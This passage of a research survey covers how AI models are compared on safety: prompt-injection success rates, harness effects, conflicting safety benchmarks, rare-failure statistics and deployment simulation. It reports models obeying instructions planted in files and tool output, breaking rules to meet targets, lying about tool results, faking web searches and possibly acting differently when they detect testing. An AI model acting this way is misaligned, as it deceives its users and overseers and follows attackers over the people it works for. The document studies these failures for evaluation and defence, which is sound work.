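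Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Part of this gap exists because Kimi K2 can't read images, so it wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a similar correlation of −0.28 between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores. They tested 19 models as agents that run shell commands rather than click on a screen. They planted 56 kinds of attack in the files, settings and command output that the agents would encounter during 40 long tasks.

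In their tests without attacks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each completed 92.5% of the tasks according to a judge model and 62.5% according to stricter test scripts. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with GPT-5.4 according to the judge, and in 25.8% and 19.6% according to automatic checks for traces of harm. GPT-5 was hijacked 2.1 times as often as GPT-5.4 by the first measure and 1.3 times as often by the second. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview also completed 92.5% of the tasks according to the judge, and attacks succeeded against it 41.9% of the time, though in a smaller set of runs.

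GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so even a success score measured under attack wouldn't have revealed its weakness. It often treated the planted instruction as one more step the task required.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

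### Ties at zero on known attacks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks came from a set of 31 public ones. CAISI chose the most effective attack for each combination of model, attacker's goal and route of entry (email, calendar or document), then tried it on new scenarios. None of the fixed attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

For the adaptive test, CAISI used a program that searches for attacks suited to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The search covered only one goal and one route of entry, so the models might rank differently on others. As in CAISI's refusal tests, the closed models had their providers' safeguards switched on.

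If a fixed set of attacks has a 0% success rate against two models, the tie may be a floor effect, because attacks that rarely work give little information about either model. Published attacks also become less effective over time, because developers can train new models to resist them. Of two models that resist every known attack, one might fail against the next new attack while the other resists thousands.

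In the competition, where people could adapt their attacks, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was twice the rate against Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Of those that had first worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier models to hijack, 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5. Anyone who tested the two Claude models only with those attacks would conclude that they were equally safe.

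Attacks that succeed against a robust model transfer much better to other models. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. To tell strong models apart, an evaluator therefore needs attacks developed against strong models, or a new search for attacks against each one.

### Evidence that better agents are safer

In some model families, more capable models do resist attack better. In the competition, attacks on Claude models succeeded less often as capability rose, from 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to hijack than Nova 1 Premier.

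The pattern isn't reliable, however. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded less often against the small GPT-5 Nano (8.4%) than against GPT-5. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families but less safe in the Qwen family.

Success and safety are also linked in individual runs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) collected 84,600 attempts at 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, compared with about 22.6% of the other attempts. In BeSafe-Bench's web results, GPT-5 similarly acted unsafely in 61% of its successes and 80% of its failures.

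One explanation is that a competent agent makes fewer mistakes of every kind. An agent that overlooks an important file, for instance, may get the answer wrong and also break a rule in the file. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern by causing more errors of both kinds, even if skill had no effect on safety. The safety grades are also uncertain. When people rechecked 17 safety criteria that the judge model had marked as failed, they agreed with it on only 10.

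These results give some reason to expect a clearly better agent to do less accidental damage, but they are less useful for comparing two agents with equal success rates, since neither is more skilled. For hijacking, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. A tie between two models from one family may therefore be better evidence of similar robustness than a tie across families, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 show that a tie within a family can still be misleading.

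### What the harness contributes

A user deals with a model and a harness together, and both affect the result. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, divide an agent's ability into two parts that add up:

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − b)

Here θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the contribution of the harness and b is the difficulty of the task.

They tested the formula by predicting results for pairs of model and harness left out of the fit, though each model and each harness appeared in other pairs. The AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Predicting from each task's average success rate gave only 0.852 and 0.839. When the fit included the left-out pairs, the formula's AUCs were 0.949 and 0.935, so the simple sum loses little accuracy when predicting pairs it wasn't fitted to.

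According to this formula, two models with equal θₘ should tie in any shared harness but may not tie in different ones. If one harness adds 0.5 more than the other, the odds of success are about 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 60% success rate to 71%.

Ge and colleagues warn that the simple sum may stop working as developers train models for particular harnesses. ShellBench suggests this has begun. The table gives pass rates for ShellBench's three leading models in Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) and Codex (OpenAI's). An attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion.

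| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Average of five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 61.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have almost equal average scores. But Fable leads by 7.6 points in Claude Code and trails by 4.7 in Codex, a swing of 12.3 points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that swing would be about 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A buyer who read only the averages could pick the weaker of the two for either harness.

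Across the 18 models that Koc and colleagues tested in all five harnesses, scores depended far more on the model than on the harness. The median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, the median gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Picking the top five is bound to shrink the gap between models, but a buyer choosing among a few tied models has also selected for similar scores, so the harness may matter as much as the model for that choice.

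The harness can affect safety as well as skill. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded, and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI. The attack succeeded again in only 102 of them (22.4%). The change of harness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because some attacks that had worked once would fail on a second try even in the original harness. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models they had originally worked on, many failed too.

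The standing instructions in a harness can also greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In a set of especially vulnerable cases, explicitly telling the agent not to follow instructions found in its data reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Other defences worked less evenly across models. Rewording everything the agent read reduced attack success by an average of 16.3 points across five models, but raised it slightly for two of them. Two models that are equally easy to hijack without a defence may therefore differ once a company adds one.

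Parity between models therefore doesn't establish parity between the agents built on them. Evaluators need to test each model with the harness and defences it will have in use.

### Contradictory safety rankings

If safety were a single trait, different safety tests should rank agents in roughly the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues checked this in May 2026 by running 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks when asked, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether they follow instructions planted in their data, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a performance target.

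The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence of agreement between the tests.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because InjecAgent barely distinguishes the models. Ten of the 12 tied at an attack success rate of 0% in its 50 cases, but the same ten ranged from 50% to 100% on AgentDojo.

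The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling because they show every attack succeeding against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. INFUSE found a success rate of 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and the previous version of Opus was the hardest model to hijack in the competition. The researchers calculated the score as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value. If that value already counted successful attacks, the scores would be reversed, and 100% would mean that no attacks succeeded.

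Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the scores reflect real vulnerability because the rankings agree across AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, but the rankings would agree just as well if the scores were reversed. W, recalculated from the published figures with a correction for ties, is about 0.2 for the scores as printed and rises to about 0.6 if the AgentDojo column is reversed. Much of that increase comes from Grok 4.20, which would then rank last on all four tests.

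Some contradictions remain whether higher numbers in the column are better or worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on three of the four tests, with 6% of harmful tasks carried out on AgentHarm, 0% on InjecAgent and the same score on AgentDojo. On ODCV-Bench, however, Opus 4.6 seriously broke the rules in 12% of runs (95% interval 6% to 20%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 45% (35% to 56%). Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest model to hijack on InjecAgent, at 42%, but had one of the lowest rates of serious rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 16%.

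These differences fit the refusal results, which suggested that safety consists of several traits. A company whose agent will read customers' emails should therefore start with a test of planted instructions, preferably one that searches for new attacks. If the agent will also work towards sales targets, the company needs to test it under that kind of pressure too.

The chosen test should also measure whether the agent does its job. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued, 24 report only safety. An agent that did nothing could get a perfect score on many of them, so a careful agent and a useless one might get the same score.

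## Failures too rare to count

A test of 1,000 runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, so an agent with that failure rate will usually tie with one that never fails. Over a million runs, the agent with the rare failure would fail about 100 times.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

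(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. If a language model has no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, so it could still fail about 3,000 times in a million requests.

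When two models both complete a test with no failures, that is weak evidence that they fail equally often. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 has a 99% chance. Both would therefore have zero failures about 36% of the time, although the first fails a hundred times as often as the second.

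The bound can also mislead when an evaluator compares it with another model's observed rate. Suppose model A has no failures in 1,000 trials and model B has two. A's upper bound is 0.3% and B's observed rate is 0.2%, so A looks worse although it did better. B's upper bound is about 0.63%, which is higher than A's. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three to compare options may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent conclusions.

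The rule assumes independent trials, but 1,000 answers are not always independent. Suppose a model always fails on one query in 1,000 and never fails on the rest, so its failure rate is 0.1%. If an evaluator draws 100 queries at random and asks each one ten times, the chance of seeing no failures is 90%, compared with 37% for 1,000 independently drawn queries. The chance is higher because repeating a query the model never fails on gives no information about the queries it does fail on.

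Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found this kind of concentration in three small models. They took school maths problems, made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and checked which versions the models got wrong. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues scored the majority answer from up to 24 attempts, which removes random errors, so single answers would show less concentration.

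### Telling two small rates apart

To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, in a test at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per model. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, that is about 235,000 trials each. The evaluator would then see about 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other. The number of failures matters more than the number of trials, so telling 1 in a million from 2 in a million takes a hundred times as many trials, about 23.5 million per model.

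The same problem affects the equivalence test described under "Equal totals with different errors". A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable for two models that score around 90% on a knowledge test. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests and one that fails once in 100 differ by only 0.99 points, so with enough trials the test would count them as equal. Choosing a smaller margin in advance is hard, because the right size depends on failure rates that nobody knows yet.

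A margin expressed as a ratio avoids this. The evaluator might call two models equal if neither fails more than twice as often as the other. When failures are rare, the logarithm of the ratio between two observed rates has a standard error of about √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of failures. If two equally reliable models are to pass the equivalence test 80% of the time, each has to produce about

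x = 2 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / ln 2)² ≈ 36

failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes roughly 360,000 trials per model. Two clean records can't pass this test at all, however long they are, because zero failures divided by zero failures gives no ratio. If both records are long enough, though, the evaluator may not need the ratio. Someone who expects 1,000 requests a year and knows that both models fail less than once in a million can ignore a tenfold difference between them.

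Differences of this size exist among models that look equally good. On one of Kim and colleagues' maths problems, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate. The estimated failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.4 times as high. On 1,000 random versions of that problem, there is about a 42% chance that both models would get a perfect score. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 53,000 trials per model to detect the difference reliably.

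Safety engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

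*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, so engineers can't simply treat the old program's record as evidence about the repaired one. An AI developer who retrains a model has the same problem. But AI evaluators have the advantage that a chatbot query usually takes seconds or minutes and thousands can run in parallel. Ten million trials, enough to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, would be very expensive but possible.

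### Elicitation probability

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because two queries that have never produced a harmful answer might have elicitation probabilities of 1% and one in a billion.

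In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it takes only one answer per query. They gave five small models 313 plainly worded harmful queries. For each query, they first took one answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table gives, for four of the models, the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

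| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per query, Llama and Qwen each give harmful help on five queries and Phi-4 on about three, which is no real difference. After 10,000 answers, Llama has given harmful help on nearly three times as many queries as Phi-4.

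Some of these harmful answers may be errors by the automated judge that graded them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the queries as harmful even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's figure of 17.9% means that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers, on average. But the judge could be less reliable on another model's style of refusal.

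Elicitation probability also determines how much an attacker gains by repeating a query. If the probability is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, an attacker has a 99% chance of success within 500 attempts, and at p = 0.1% the chance is 39%. After 5,000 attempts, both chances are above 99%. So a tenfold difference in p between two models matters a great deal if an attacker can make a few hundred attempts, but very little if they can make thousands.

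This formula can overstate the danger if p varies between targets. In the hijacking competition described in the last section, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had had that chance, 500 attempts on any scenario would have had a 92% chance of at least one success. But in 24 of the 37 scenarios, attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.5.

### Forecasting the worst query in a larger sample

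Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure each one's elicitation probability p. They then convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. For example, p = 1% gives ψ = −1.53 and p = 50% gives ψ = 0.37.

The next step is to rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. Write S(ψ) for the share of all queries that score above ψ. The highest of 1,000 scores has an S of about 1/1,000, the second highest about 2/1,000, and so on. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of S becomes nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores:

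ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst query among n, they find the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast elicitation probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Jones and colleagues print the solution with ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which must be a slip. If a = −10 and the worst of 1,000 queries has p = 1%, then b is about −22.2, and the printed version would give p = 95% for the worst of those queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

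Each unit of ln n raises Q by −1/a, so the slope determines how quickly the risk grows with scale. Suppose that for each of two models, the worst query among 1,000 has a 1% elicitation probability, but the score rises by 0.1 per unit of ln n for model A and 0.3 for model B.

| Number of queries | Worst query for A | Worst query for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 31% |
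| 1,000,000 | 10% | 56% |

Models A and B have the same elicitation probability on the worst query in the test, but among a million queries, B's worst query produces the behaviour more than half the time. B would even look safer in most of the test, because on the same two lines, the tenth-worst of the 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of about 0.3% for A and 0.01% for B. B's risk is concentrated in fewer queries, so the elicitation probability of its worst query rises faster as the number of queries grows.

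The line also gives the frequency of queries that fail more than half the time, which is about one in 550,000 for B and about one in 170 billion for A. If the lines stay straight that far out, a product that handles a million queries a day would get one or two such queries daily with B and would probably never get one with A.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each, and calculated the probability that two Claude models and their base models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

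The ten-highest method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72%. However, the ten-highest method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

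Forecasts were much closer in a smaller test that used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key ingredient or step. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, probably partly because these elicitation probabilities were larger and a probability can't go above 100%.

In the example with models A and B, the forecasts of 10% and 56% differ by less than a factor of six, so an error of the size seen in the main experiment could reverse their order. Jones and colleagues tested such comparisons directly by using forecasts to choose which of two AI models would write the more effective harmful query for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An evaluator could therefore use them to find large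 differences between models, but not to confirm that two models are equal.

The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers may break this assumption by adapting their queries to the model, and ordinary users may break it by finding new uses for the model.

Forecasts can fail even when the assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split real chatbot prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

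They attribute part of the error to noise from having only a few high scores. The distribution of this noise is the same for every model apart from its scale. Another part arises when the line of high scores bends, which happens more in some models than others. The forecast will also be too low if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks. Two models with the same forecast can have very different worst cases because the bend and the missing queries affect them differently.

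### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its high scores continue the line. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than six when the model was simply trained to leak less.

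In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. Training for the forecast reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The advantage of training for the forecast therefore depends on the task.

A predictable model can still be dangerous. In one version of the password game, the researchers left out the safeguard that stops training from raising a query's risk. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

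Gains were smaller on the toxic prompts from real users. A form of training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The researchers have trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of query used in training. For now, an evaluator comparing a model trained this way with an ordinary one should expect the ordinary model's forecast to be less reliable.

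### Sampling from a less safe version

Estimating how often a query produces a harmful answer takes many samples when such answers are rare. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of containing one. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two models.

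Let P(x) be the chance that the model under test gives answer x, and R(x) the chance that the less safe model gives it. Set h(x) = 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

p = Σₓ P(x) h(x) = Σₓ R(x) · [P(x) / R(x)] · h(x)

The second sum is an average over answers from the less safe model, with each harmful answer weighted by P(x) / R(x). Suppose 20% of that model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under it as under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers with a weight of 1/2,000 each, and the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

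Angell and colleagues create the less safe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They mix this version with the original model because the importance weights become erratic if the two differ too much. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from direct sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to a closed model.

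Small changes in wording greatly affected the results. Angell and colleagues had another AI model paraphrase each harmful query 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The table shows the estimates for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

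On the original wording, Qwen was about 200 times as likely as Phi-4 to give a harmful answer, but only 2.4 times as likely on each model's worst paraphrase. Neither ratio is a good summary of how the models compare on this subject. The smallest estimates are also uncertain, because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

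*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to much rarer events. Its method trains the model's weights to make the event more common, guided by a related signal such as the probabilities of certain words, so it can start without an example of the event. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The tests used two small models and artificial events, such as the presence of particular words, whose true probabilities the researchers could work out separately.

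Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is too low. If a model can produce a harmful answer in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the less safe version used for sampling almost never produces one of them, nearly every run will give an estimate close to 1 in 20,000 with a small standard error. The true probability is twice that. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights of the sampled answers can't rule out such an error. If the error is larger for one model than for another, equally risky models will seem to differ, and models that differ in risk may seem equally risky.

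Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to questions instead of answers. Their program tries random versions of a maths problem, records which names and numbers occur in the failures, and samples those more often. In the best case, it reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 156 times fewer trials. When failures were spread more evenly, it saved few or no trials.

### When the choice of prompts decides the comparison

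*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for failures that come in degrees, such as answers that are far too long. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights. It sends the model 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that drew the longest answers, and generates variations on them that still draw answers at least that long. It repeats this until enough answers pass the chosen limit.

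With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the program narrowed the prompts to the top tenth three times, and 33.5% of the final set produced answers longer than the limit of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The program used 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would have found only about one such answer. GPT-5.4 exceeded the same limit on about 1 prompt in 76.

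Those rates apply only to the prompts in the test, which are strings of tokens that the program selects using a small language model. Eshra and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, on prompts selected using two different small models, and estimated how often each began repeating itself. With the first set of prompts, the rates were 5.7% for Nemotron and 5.0% for Qwen. With the second, they were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference. These are single estimates, and the researchers repeated only a few of their others to check how much they varied. But the much larger gap on the second set is a good reason not to assume that models with similar rates on one set of prompts will have similar rates on another.

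### Kinds of query that nobody sampled

Forecasting, importance sampling and Eshra and colleagues' method all start from a set of queries, and none can detect a failure that occurs only on a kind of query missing from that set. A kind that makes up 0.1% of use has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 random queries. Suppose it is absent, and that model A never fails on such queries while model B always does. The two models could still have the same elicitation probability on every query in the test, and therefore the same forecast. Over a million requests, B would have about 1,000 more failures than A.

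The rule of three does allow for such queries if the test is a random sample of real use. Its upper bound of 0.3% applies to the overall failure rate, including failures on kinds of query that didn't come up. The other methods can estimate much smaller rates from the same number of queries, but only by assuming that other queries resemble those in the sample. Random sampling of past use, including replayed conversations (see the next section), doesn't cover queries that people have not yet thought to send, which attackers have a reason to look for.

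## Whether behaviour under test carries over to real use

Two models that tie on thousands of test items may still behave differently from each other in real use. Real situations may differ from those in the test, for example because conversations are longer or the tools work differently. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

In item response theory, both reasons amount to a change in an item's parameters between the test and real use. This resembles differential item functioning (DIF), where an item's parameters differ between groups of test takers. Suppose models A and B both have θ = 2, and a dangerous request has a = 1 and b = −1 in a test, so each model refuses it 95% of the time. If the request is harder to refuse in real use, with b = 1, the rate falls to 73%. If this change affects both models, they still tie. But if it affects only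 B, because only B relied on signs that it was being tested, A would comply with about 47 such requests in 1,000 and B with about 269. The test results would be the same in either case.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test more realistic is to build it from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method that does this, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe its five steps:

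1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each one up to a particular message from the user and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of these answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
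5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

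The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before they first looked at the real rates. They had improved their method since GPT-5.4 was released, so not all of these forecasts predate the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the simulation was

The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search.

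| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release. In the published figures, GPT-5.4's real rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

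In the main statistical test, the simulation was also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But an evaluator doesn't know before release which rates will change.

The simulation outperformed a more traditional test that uses real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. For the 13 large changes, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times and the chosen prompts seven times. For all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the chosen prompts 16 times.

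In three of the six errors that the chosen prompts produced on large changes, models scored the same even though their rates in real use differed. All four models scored 0% on the prompts about extremism, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast a rise, but only to 1.3 per 100,000.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. To isolate the effect of the environment, they kept the model and conversations the same and had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the simulation. They estimate that the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the differences in environment.

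Such errors matter less for comparing models if they affect all the models equally. The simulated rates of harassment for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 52% to 58% of the real ones, but the three models ranked the same in both. If an error affects only one model, though, the simulation can make two very different models look equal.

Whether two models tie may also depend on when the evaluator collected the conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which should make the forecast better suited to current use.

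### Simulations of agents and by outsiders

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each action can depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the evaluator wants to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. It gave that model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to services.

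A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated runs looked realistic to one model, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, although GPT-5.4's simulated and real misbehaviour rates were also similar in this setting.

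Buyers comparing models from different companies can't use either company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat collection, replaying 100,000 conversations with each of three models. The results correctly showed which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat could therefore reveal a large difference between two models, but a tie would be weak evidence that they behave equally in use. The models tested were all from OpenAI, and WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may be less useful for other companies' models.

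### What a simulation is too small to find

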